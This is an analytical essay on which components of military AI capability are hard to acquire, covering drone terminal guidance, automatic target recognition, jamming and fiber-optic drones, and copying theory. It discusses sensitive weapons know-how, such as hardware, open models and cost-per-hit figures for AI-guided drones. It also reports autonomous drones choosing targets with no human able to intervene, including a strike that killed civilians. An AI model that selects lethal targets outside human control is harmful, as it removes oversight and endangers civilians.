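# Which Parts of Military AI Capability Are Hard to Acquire

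## What a military AI capability is made of

A military AI capability is the ability of a trained force to produce a military effect with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The effect may be a destroyed vehicle, a timely warning, or a list of targets that a staff would otherwise have needed days to compile. The definition starts from what the force can do because an army can own good software and machines and still be unable to do anything new with them.

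People often use "military AI capability" to mean only a model, a weapon or a program. A model is trained software, a file that engineers can copy. Engineers in Ukraine often start from free models. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes firms building drone software on open-source computer-vision models. A weapon is a machine, which may or may not carry a model. A program is a budget, an office and a set of contracts, and it can run for years without giving anyone a capability. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) recalls an example from his time as an Army aviation officer. The US Army paired its Apache helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance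 drones from 2014 until 2025, although units had begun leaving the Shadows behind on combat deployments before the pairing ended.

American planners use a checklist called DOTMLPF-P, which stands for doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. When a force finds that it cannot do something, planners go through the eight items to decide whether the gap calls for new equipment or some other change, according to AcqNotes' *DOTMLPF-P Analysis*, a reference page on US defense procurement. The Defense Acquisition University, in wording reprinted in Soldier Systems' *DOTMLPF*, describes doctrine as "the way we fight" and materiel, the only one of the eight items that covers equipment, as all the "stuff". The Pentagon has since abolished the requirements process that the checklist was part of. Steckler, though no admirer of that process,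 thinks its end removed a slow but useful way of defining what the military needs.

For AI the checklist is too coarse in some places and silent in others. The list below is finer.

| Part | What it is | Nearest item on the US checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained software that recognizes, predicts or ranks | Materiel |
| Computing | The processor a drone carries, or the servers behind a headquarters | Materiel |
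| Data | Current images, signals and combat records for training and updating the model | None |
| Systems integration | Making sensors, software, networks and weapons from different makers work as one | None (NATO adds "interoperability") |
| Testing | Trials by ordinary users in realistic combat conditions, including jamming | None |
| Doctrine | The agreed way of fighting: who uses a system, when and under whose authority | Doctrine, organization, policy |
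| Trained people | Pilots, engineers, staff officers, commanders | Training, leadership, personnel |
| Components and production | Motors, batteries and chips, and the factories that replace losses | Materiel, facilities |

Data goes out of date faster than most army equipment, although planners could class both as "materiel". A rifle will still work next year, but a recognition model trained on today's data will get worse as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. CSIS's interviewees therefore described a need for constant updates from the battlefield.

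### Headquarters software and drones

Most of the evidence about these parts comes from two kinds of system. The first is decision-support software, which gathers and ranks information for a person who decides. Headquarters use it, usually on powerful central computers, for jobs such as searching drone footage, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic for things that deserve a commander's attention. The best-known examples are Maven in the United States and Delta in Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the French think tank Ifri and based on interviews and open sources, describes such tools as filters that cut the time from observation to decision from days to minutes while leaving the decision to people.

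The second family is AI on drones. The model has to run on a processor that the drone can lift and power, and the owner often expects to lose the drone on its first flight.

Quick success with AI tools in headquarters is weak evidence that armies will adopt AI drones at the same speed. A headquarters tool can spread through an army as a software update, and if it suggests a bad target, an analyst has a chance to catch the mistake. A drone needs a factory, a supply of parts and a crew, and once it loses contact with that crew, nobody can check what it does. Steckler considers software-only tools simpler to build and scale, and he chose to study drones as one of the hardest cases.

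### From remote control to autonomous weapons

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera, often to crash it into a target. Kostiuk and colleagues report that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties at the front in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025, based on an interview with a Ukrainian officer commanding a drone-control platoon. Most FPV drones have little autonomy, so the pilot steers from launch to impact, and Steckler judges that most are only as effective as the person flying them.

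With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, such as a vehicle, and software steers the drone to it, usually over the final few hundred meters. The simplest versions follow a patch of contrast in the picture without identifying the object.

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, so it may detect a tank before the pilot does. Officials and manufacturers told CSIS that its range has grown from 300 meters to about 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. The software can be used with different degrees of human control. If a pilot accepts or rejects each suggested target, specialists call the human "in the loop". If the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the human is "on the loop".

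The top level is the autonomous weapon system, which Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such autonomy has reached the Ukrainian battlefield since March 2025, when CSIS reported that it did not exist there. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had picked its final target on its own. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarized by Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried small Nvidia computers. On the one from the Zaporizhzhia strike, experts found stored terrain images for keeping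 the drone on course and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

All of this comes from one side in the war. *Times* reporters photographed the computers inside two other wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, the physical details are specific, and later reports are consistent with them. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, cites Ukrainian intelligence on drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on December 2.

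The borders between these levels are blurry. In the Zaporizhzhia case, an operator is thought to have sent the drone to the gas station, and its software to have settled on something there, such as the propane tanks. Readers could disagree about whether the person or the software chose the target. Saying the software did seems closer to the Pentagon's wording, since nobody could intervene after launch. Still, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Ukraine had no legal definition of the term when CSIS studied it. Ukrainians often call any drone with a few automatic functions "autonomous", so a maker's use of the word is little help in deciding which level a drone belongs to.

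### Why jamming favored onboard AI, and the rival answer

Electronic warfare means jamming, faking or intercepting radio and satellite-navigation signals. An ordinary FPV drone needs radio to receive the pilot's commands and to send back video, and many larger drones and missiles also depend on satellite navigation. A jammer can block either kind of signal with noise. Spoofing gives a satellite-navigation receiver false coordinates. Listening posts can also detect a drone's frequency and pass it to the jammers.

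Kostiuk and colleagues describe how this contest escalated. In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometers away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and the Ukrainians countered with signal amplifiers and remote antennas. When FPV strike drones arrived in early 2023, jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or vehicle could carry. Jamming also made precision weapons less accurate. Experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian foundation that trains drone crews, told the Ifri researchers that the accuracy of satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of the 2023 offensive.

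The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred meters, where the drone drops low behind terrain and comes close to the jammers guarding the target. Onboard AI is appealing because a drone that can hold its target, or navigate by comparing its camera picture with stored images, relies much less on signals that can be jammed. Molfar Intelligence Institute points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles matched images of the ground in the 1980s. A small computer that costs a few hundred dollars or less can now do similar work on an expendable drone.

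Fiber-optic drones are a competing way to avoid jamming. Commands and video travel through a thin glass fiber that unspools behind the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Ukraine experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to scale it up, and Russia expanded its own production from November 2024. Russian models fly 10 to 25 kilometers, and some reports put the longest range at 50 or even 65. The fiber makes the aircraft heavier, slower and less agile.

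The cable makes it harder to say which parts of a capability an army needs, because it solves much of the same problem as terminal guidance without a model, training data or an onboard AI chip. Neither method has replaced the other. The cable keeps a skilled pilot busy for the whole flight, while onboard AI reduces the need for skill and for a link but requires data, processors and testing.

Autonomy also changes what jamming does for the defender. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, explained in the *Financial Times* (2026) that a jammed drone with AI target detection will by default keep searching for a target while it has fuel, but under a different setting will strike anywhere. In a city, either outcome can kill people no one had targeted.

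### One strike, step by step

A Ukrainian unit that wants to stop a Russian armored vehicle moving toward the front at dusk might use an FPV drone with terminal guidance. Each stage of the strike depends on a different part of the capability.

The first stage is detection. A reconnaissance drone circles overhead, and its crew or recognition software notices the vehicle in the video. This takes sensors, people, and a model trained on recent pictures of Russian vehicles under nets and improvised armor. Without the people or the software, the vehicle goes unnoticed in hours of footage. A model trained on old data may miss the vehicle or flag a plywood decoy.

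The sighting then has to reach someone who can act on it, which takes systems integration. The Ukrainian military increasingly requires makers of drones and sensors to feed their data into a shared picture of the battlefield. If the reconnaissance crew's software cannot exchange data with the strike crew's, someone has to pass on the position by voice or chat message, and a moving vehicle may be somewhere else by then.

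Doctrine governs the next stage, in which someone decides whether to attack and with what. In the scheme that a Ukrainian manufacturers' association described to CSIS, reconnaissance drones, strike drones and artillery belong to a single chain of command, and small drones wear down the defenses around an important target before the artillery destroys it. If no one has assigned the targets, two crews may use drones on the same vehicle while another vehicle drives past. Friendly jammers can also bring down friendly drones, so units have to coordinate their jamming, in some cases down to the platoon, a group of a few dozen soldiers.

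Before launch, the crew chooses a drone with a night camera and guidance suited to ground vehicles. Makers tune each guidance module to a particular airframe, and crews cannot swap modules in the field, so the unit must already have the right drone. Having enough of them depends on components and production, and a unit that runs short will let some targets go. CSIS's interviewees reported eight or nine drones per target without autonomous navigation, compared with one or two with it.

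The pilot steers the drone toward the vehicle by video, and a poor pilot can crash it into a tree line. The drone's radio also has to withstand the jamming the enemy is using that month, and only testing under such conditions can show beforehand whether it will. Steckler recounts that the American Switchblade, a small flying munition, went to Ukraine after limited initial testing and underperformed there because it was unprepared for that level of electronic warfare.

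In the last few hundred meters of a drone's flight, the pilot's video begins to break up. The pilot locks on to the target vehicle, and the model and onboard processor guide the drone the rest of the way. Without them, the drone usually crashes or misses when the link drops. The most quoted figure in the field concerns this stage: strike success rises from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. The figure comes from CSIS's interviews, not a controlled trial, and the Ukrainians it describes expected a hit within a reasonable radius of the target, not at a chosen point on it. The software may also lock on to a wreck, because it still has trouble distinguishing destroyed vehicles from working ones.

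The last stage is damage assessment. The reconnaissance drone, still overhead, films the result. Without this footage, the crew does not know whether to send a second drone, and its commander cannot remove the vehicle from the target list. Engineers also lose examples of known hits and misses that they would use to improve the model. Damage is especially hard to assess when the attacking drones carry no radio, because they send nothing back. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whose work Kryzhanivska summarizes, argues that Russia assesses damage in Kyiv by attacking in daylight and collecting the videos that residents post.

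## What "hard to acquire" means

A drone strike depends on some parts that are free to anyone with an internet connection and others that take an army years to build. Asking four questions about each part is therefore more informative than calling military AI as a whole "hard to acquire."

How hard a part is to acquire depends partly on how long a competent force that lacks it needs to get it working, and on whether money shortens the wait. A rich army can pay extra to get processors next month, but no amount of money will get it commanders with ten years' experience by then. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli, who studies military technology at ETH Zurich, gave the example of Chinese jet engines. China had worked on them since the 1980s and invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but its most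 advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Gilli argued that wanting something badly does not make it quick to achieve, though he did not claim that China would never succeed.

How hard a part is to acquire also depends on whether a force can copy or steal it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) recounts that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use the information.

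Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers to AI in the US military, because research would intensify, reviews would shorten and every level of command would want the tools. Even then, the United States would lack substitutes for Chinese drone components, and integrating new tools with one another on a large scale would remain complex.

How hard military AI is to acquire depends heavily on the size of the war, and a limited war evidently leaves many obstacles in place. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets. The Pentagon also had a board with the power to waive many of its own rules, yet the department missed its July deadline for the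 first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

A part can be hard to acquire in one way and easy in another. Most countries could not copy an advanced processor, but many can buy one. A legal review might take a year in peacetime and an afternoon in a crisis. A part is most clearly hard to acquire when getting it takes years, more money barely speeds that up, nobody can steal it, and war doesn't remove the obstacles.

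### Hard to invent, expensive, hard to keep current

Each of these is different from being hard to acquire. Researchers needed decades to make computers recognize objects in pictures, but anyone can now download the result. A country can also be early to use a technology and still struggle to exploit it. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did.

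Some cheap things are hard to get, even for buyers with enough money to get expensive things easily. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials for their centrifuges and plenty of information, yet many of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually learned that technicians needed to wear gloves, because assembling the parts with bare hands left tiny traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines.

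An army can also acquire something quickly and lose it just as quickly, as when recognition models go out of date. Andrea Gilli, Mauro's brother and co-author, told Gady that experience in defense production also fades quickly when nobody uses it. An army needs the ability to renew parts like these, and that ability can be much harder to acquire than the parts themselves.

### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

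A bottleneck is the part of a capability that limits how soon or how well a force gains it. A chokepoint is a bottleneck that an outsider can observe and close. Most bottlenecks are not chokepoints, so outsiders cannot use them to restrict the capability.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of both. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe control over fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that powers a bomb, as the most prominent barrier to the spread of these weapons. Making the material takes large plants, which inspectors can look for and suppliers can refuse to equip. A weapons program is also limited by the judgment of experienced designers, which inspectors can't control.

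Governments can sometimes track how expertise spreads, though. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists and commonly sent some of the first generation abroad to train. After the Cold War, Western governments worried about Russian weapons scientists leaving for rogue states, but few people watched who was entering Russia to learn. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Closer attention to trainees might have narrowed that route, so expertise is still a chokepoint, but a weak one.

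An American drone manufacturer that cannot do without Chinese components has a bottleneck that Beijing can see and exploit by cutting off the supply. A shortage of good pilots in a Ukrainian drone unit is also a bottleneck, but outsiders can do little about it. Governments can also restrict access to things that are not bottlenecks. For example, a government could shut down a website that hosts an open-source vision model, but other copies would remain on thousands of computers.

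### Buying a technology and adopting it

Scholars disagree about why armies with access to the same technology end up with unequal capabilities. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) treats a military innovation as a new way of fighting, which takes more than owning the equipment. An adopter needs money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. If the price is too high, a state will look for an alternative, such as an ally that already has the capability, and even a rich army may fail if it has to reorganize too much.

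This adoption-capacity theory is more convincing as a description than as a forecasting tool, because an organization's ability to change is hard to measure in advance. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a measure of its rigidity. Gilli and Gilli objected on H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, that size would be a better measure. Without an agreed measure, it is too easy to explain any failure afterwards as a lack of organizational capacity.

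For AI, one of the two demands may be low and the other high. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first movers to gain little lasting advantage in most uses of AI, since it is a general-purpose technology that many countries and companies are developing. But he also thinks that using it well in war could require a great deal of organizational change.

Ding and Dafoe doubt that latecomers benefit from a technology being general-purpose. They describe such a technology as one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change to fit it. Factories gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. An army has to rebuild its communications, transport, fortifications and weapons in a similar way, so the benefits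 come late and from many directions. Ding and Dafoe argue that because civilians do most of the work on these technologies, armies that can draw on a strong civilian base of talent, industry and infrastructure benefit most.

Ding and Dafoe's main case is electricity. By their calculation, Russia's output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. This is limited evidence for a theory, because it covers one technology and mainly two countries, and Britain had other advantages over Russia. They try to address this by also comparing how the two countries adopted submarines, which they class as a narrower technology.

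Some military AI has also since been adopted faster than a decades-long process would suggest. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that Maven's first job, detecting objects in drone video, went from training to live use in under a year, and that updates to Ukraine's Delta reached units in days. But Kreps mainly worries that doctrine, training and oversight have lagged behind. Her examples are compatible with Ding and Dafoe's theory if the software part of the transformation is quick and nearly everything else is slow.

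### Why copies fall short

Horowitz and Ding mostly ask what an army does with a technology once it is available. Gilli and Gilli ask whether a state can catch up by copying a weapon. They argue that copying is worthwhile only under two conditions. The imitator must be able to build up, fairly easily, the laboratories, factories and skilled workforce (its "absorptive capacity") needed to use a foreign design. The innovator's know-how must also spread fast enough for the copy to arrive before the weapon is obsolete.

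Both conditions held a century ago. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-made warships, and by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Since then weapons have become far more complex. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s and 300,000 in one of the 2010s, and each added part can interfere with the others. The F-4 Phantom had 1,000 lines of software in 1958, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. Three screw heads protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can expose a stealth aircraft to radar. Gilli and Gilli argue that these demands are so specialized that a country can no longer convert its civilian factories to making advanced weapons, as the United States did in the Second World War.

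That last step conflicts with Ding and Dafoe, who see civilian industry as the main source of strength. The two sides are probably thinking of different machines. Few civilian customers need anything like a stealth coating. An FPV drone uses commercial motors, cameras and processors, so a strong civilian electronics industry helps a great deal in making one. For a large, fast autonomous combat aircraft, the argument from complexity would mostly hold again.

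Gilli and Gilli also rely on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down or copy as files. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the classic case for its importance in weapons in a chapter that draws partly on the first atomic bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought building the bomb would be easy once someone had produced the plutonium. Early plans called for six theoretical physicists and a dozen experimentalists, plus assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

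MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By their account, a new designer needs five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and given up.

Their third kind of evidence comes closest to a test of copying. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the Soviet team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

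This evidence is good but should be discounted somewhat. Much of the four years went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, which drawings could not have replaced. The designers had an interest in stressing their own judgment when a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded. And *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, allows that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier where a crude version is good enough.

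### Free software and cheap drones

The best reason to doubt this whole line of argument is that crude drones are often good enough. A small drone is closer to a hobby kit than to a stealth fighter. Copying a model file costs nothing, and the copy performs exactly as well as the original on the same pictures. If an armed group can buy the drone and download the model, we may not learn much from the history of propellers and plutonium.

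The imitation theorists also have a poor forecasting record on drones. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an article by the two Gillis in The Diplomat, predicted that only the most advanced and wealthiest countries would field drones capable of affecting the global balance of power, and that armed groups would do better with mortars and car bombs. The forecast drew on their study *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), which found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt combat-effective drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. A few years later, drones were causing most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. Turkey, which the 2016 article described as unable to build its own version of the American Predator, had become a major exporter of armed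 drones.

The brothers had judged drones by the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, which are large aircraft that need satellites, ground stations and long experience to operate. The drones that spread widely in Ukraine did not need most of this. The Diplomat article was right that simple countermeasures would bring down many drones, but heavy losses matter much less when a replacement costs a few hundred dollars.

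Armed groups took advantage of this early. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State used commercial quadcopters to scout and to drop small explosives on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that about 70 drones were in the air on one day and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. For a few months the group could attack from the air beneath American fighter jets. But it had no production base for these aircraft and no effective response when the US-led coalition brought in jammers and bombed its drone workshops. It lost the city in July 2017.

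The Houthis in Yemen had help from a state. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2018 that their Qasef-1 attack drone, which they presented as their own design, was virtually identical to an Iranian model, and that they had assembled it from components shipped from abroad. The drone let the Houthis, who had no working air force, strike well behind the front, but they still depended on foreign parts to make drones.

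Neither case involved AI that chose targets. Pilots steered the quadcopters, and the Qasef-1 flew to coordinates set before launch. The cases are good evidence that small, simple aircraft easily pass the copying test, but only indirect evidence about guidance software. That software should be even easier to copy, but a group that cannot replace its drones or retrain its models may not benefit from it for long.

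### A working system, handed over

Suppose a friendly power gives a mid-sized state all the digital files for a drone: the parts list, the code, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The drone has terminal guidance and has worked well in Ukraine. The friendly power sends no engineers. The state has a competent army, good universities and a few electronics firms, but it has never fought with such drones. Nobody has run this experiment, so the timings below are estimates pieced together from the cases above.

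After one month, engineers can run the model on a desktop computer and watch it track vehicles in Ukrainian video. If the parts are on open sale, they may also have a few drones flying, and a minister can watch one hit a parked truck. But the army does not know how well the drone would work against its own likely enemy, whose vehicles, terrain and jamming may be nothing like those its makers planned for.

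After six months, the state might have several hundred drones and an enthusiastic unit to fly them. Against an enemy without jammers or decoys, that unit could already do real damage. By then, most problems come from substituted parts. For example, when the camera on the parts list sells out and its replacement has a slightly different lens, guidance tuned to the original airframe begins to miss. The engineers can see in the code which settings the designers chose, but not which ones they tried and rejected, or why. This is the same kind of problem as the Iranian gloves, but a failed drone test costs only a few hundred dollars and takes an afternoon, which is the best reason to expect the copying to go much faster than it did for the Soviet bomb.

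After three years, the result depends mostly on whether the state has been at war. An army that has been fighting will have collected its own footage, retrained the model many times and rebuilt the aircraft around whatever parts it could get. Its drone may have little in common with the one it was given, just as the first British bomb differed significantly from the American design its makers set out to copy. An army that has been at peace may have a warehouse full of drones suited to the fighting of three years ago and a manual nobody has tested in combat. Either army is probably still importing its processors.

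The outcome would be quite different if twenty of the original engineers and pilots came with the hard drive. They could show the state's engineers in a few weeks much of what those engineers had to rediscover by trial and error over six months. The weights alone might save the state a few months at most, since it could have started from an open-source model.

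## Target recognition, guidance software and onboard chips

Good vision software is already free, so a donated model would save a mid-sized state only a few months. The AI itself is now mostly the easy part of military AI when the software follows a target a person has chosen. This is much less true when the software has to find the target, and least true when the people nearby may be civilians. Russia is the best example of the AI being the easy part. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) calls the country a laggard in frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Yet in July 2026 it flew a drone into Zaporizhzhia that, according to Ukrainian investigators, picked its own final target.

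### How terminal guidance works

CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for FPV drones. The pilot flies toward the target by video as usual. When a truck appears in the enlarged part of the picture, the pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around it, and the software takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another works the controls, and a small neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline as the view changes. The camera and the computer are both on board, so the drone keeps flying toward the truck if a jammer or a hill cuts the link to the pilot.

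Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the software flies the drone only for the last 100 to 1,000 meters. The pilot still has to fly it to within that range and find a target worth hitting.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, uses contrast-following guidance, the simplest kind. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, while the Lancet, a more refined drone, costs around $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025.

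The best evidence that terminal guidance is easy to acquire is how fast it spread. In early 2024 it still did not work on small, cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense, and Russia had apparently dropped it from the Lancet. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered that year, 10,000 were AI-guided, though Bondar thinks the real total may have been higher. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on the longer-range drones that hunt Russian supply convoys.

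### Why small models are enough

A drone's vision model needs to handle only a few kinds of object, seen through one type of camera from a fairly predictable height, while a general-purpose model has to cope with almost any photograph. Engineers start from an open-source model that has learned to recognise edges, shapes and common objects by training on large public image collections. They retrain it on a much smaller set of pictures of the objects it needs to recognise at the front.

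Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian teams often build these sets for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft may be of little use for training an FPV drone that attacks from just above the treetops. Ukrainians had at first hoped to build one huge system for everything, but the defense ministry's analysis team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one.

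Small models also run fast enough on cheap processors, and engineers can quickly retrain and replace them when the enemy's vehicles change. But a model trained for one set of conditions can fail badly in another.

### What the success rates mean

CSIS's figures of 10–20 percent success without guidance and 70–80 percent with it are based on agreement among several interviewees from the military and from companies, some of which sell the product. In The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, says the industry needs standard benchmarks for how AI drones perform in battle. The industry presumably had no such benchmarks when CSIS did its interviews.

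The gain from guidance software depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. If guided drones hit 75 percent of the time, the software multiplies an ordinary pilot's success rate by at least five and an expert's by 1.5 to 2.5.

Even a strike counted as a success may only disable a tank, because CSIS's loose standard of accuracy does not require hitting the tank's weak spot. Guidance also cannot help a drone that is shot down on the way. The 75 percent rate leaves little room for such losses, so it may include only the drones that got close enough to lock on.

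Still, a much smaller gain could pay for itself. If a drone costs $500, a unit with a 15 percent success rate needs an average of 6.7 drones (1 ÷ 0.15) per hit, which cost about $3,330. At 75 percent, it needs 1.3 drones, which cost about $670.

Published prices for guidance modules vary widely because they cover different things. Azhnyuk told CSIS for its 2025 study that The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer board with software, cost around $50 to $100. By August 2026 the cheapest version of the company's TFL-1 module cost $150, according to The Strategist. The higher price may reflect a better product or the difference between bulk and list prices. Prices of around $300 are consistent with a more powerful class of computer. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which Russia uses, costs a few hundred dollars without a camera or targeting software.

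| Illustrative $500 drone | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 15% | 6.7 | $3,330 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| $50 module | 75% | 1.3 | $730 |
| $150 module | 75% | 1.3 | $870 |
| $300 module | 75% | 1.3 | $1,070 |

For an ordinary pilot, even the $300 module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15 percent to 24 percent. A skilled pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time would need to reach 64 percent to break even. The software would therefore still be worth its price for most of the army if the CSIS rates were far too high, though perhaps not for its best crews. These calculations leave out the pilots' time and the danger of each extra flight, both of which strengthen the case for guidance.

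### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone central to the debate over whether any army has fielded a weapon that chooses its own targets. Drawing on reports from Ukrainian specialists who have taken several apart, Bondar describes a crudely built aircraft with Chinese motors and batteries, a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometers. Its computer is a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. It navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain, and a laser altimeter helps it fly low. To find targets, it reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector from 2020 that is free to download.

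V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been in contact with them for at least part of the flight. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could redirect them after launch and there was no control signal to jam. Based on this hardware and how the drones behaved in flight, Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

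But a drone without a radio could fly to stored coordinates, as missiles have done for decades, instead of choosing its own target. Such a drone could still use a Jetson, because matching the ground against stored images takes computing power, though DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that it would have no use for one. The case for autonomy therefore has to rest on the software and on what people have seen these drones do.

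In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own target. But the incident is weak evidence of autonomy, because a person may have redirected the group. V2Us that came down over the next two months still had modems.

Steckler wrote in August 2026 that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement" and that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war are far from autonomous. Despite the apparent contradiction, he and Bondar can both be right, because he is describing the millions of drones that the two countries build each year, along with the state of the American military, while Bondar is describing one unusual type.

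The answer also depends on how autonomy is defined. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in mid-2026, sets a stricter standard than the Pentagon's. The machine must take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy by that standard and that the V2U comes closest, but they also call the V2U "fully autonomous".

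The strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is better evidence than anything known about the V2U, because investigators could read the drone's targeting code, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the original *New York Times* report. According to DroneXL, which drew on the same reporting, Russia had begun test flights of AI-guided Molniyas like this one in May, after several months of testing self-targeting on the V2U. On some V2U flights, a person picked the target and the software handled only the final approach, so the V2U looks like a test bed whose autonomy varied from flight to flight. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov had written that Russia was using the V2U to train a neural network.

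Most drones still need a pilot to choose their targets, but Russia showed at Zaporizhzhia that a cheap drone can select one unaided. That drone failed to get around an apartment building on its way to the gas station and exploded against a wall. It is unknown how often such drones hit their intended targets.

Ukraine may have done so earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that in mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and a drone developer has a commercial reason to make it. Kramer also reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems, but by most accounts it has not used them widely.

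### What recognition software still gets wrong
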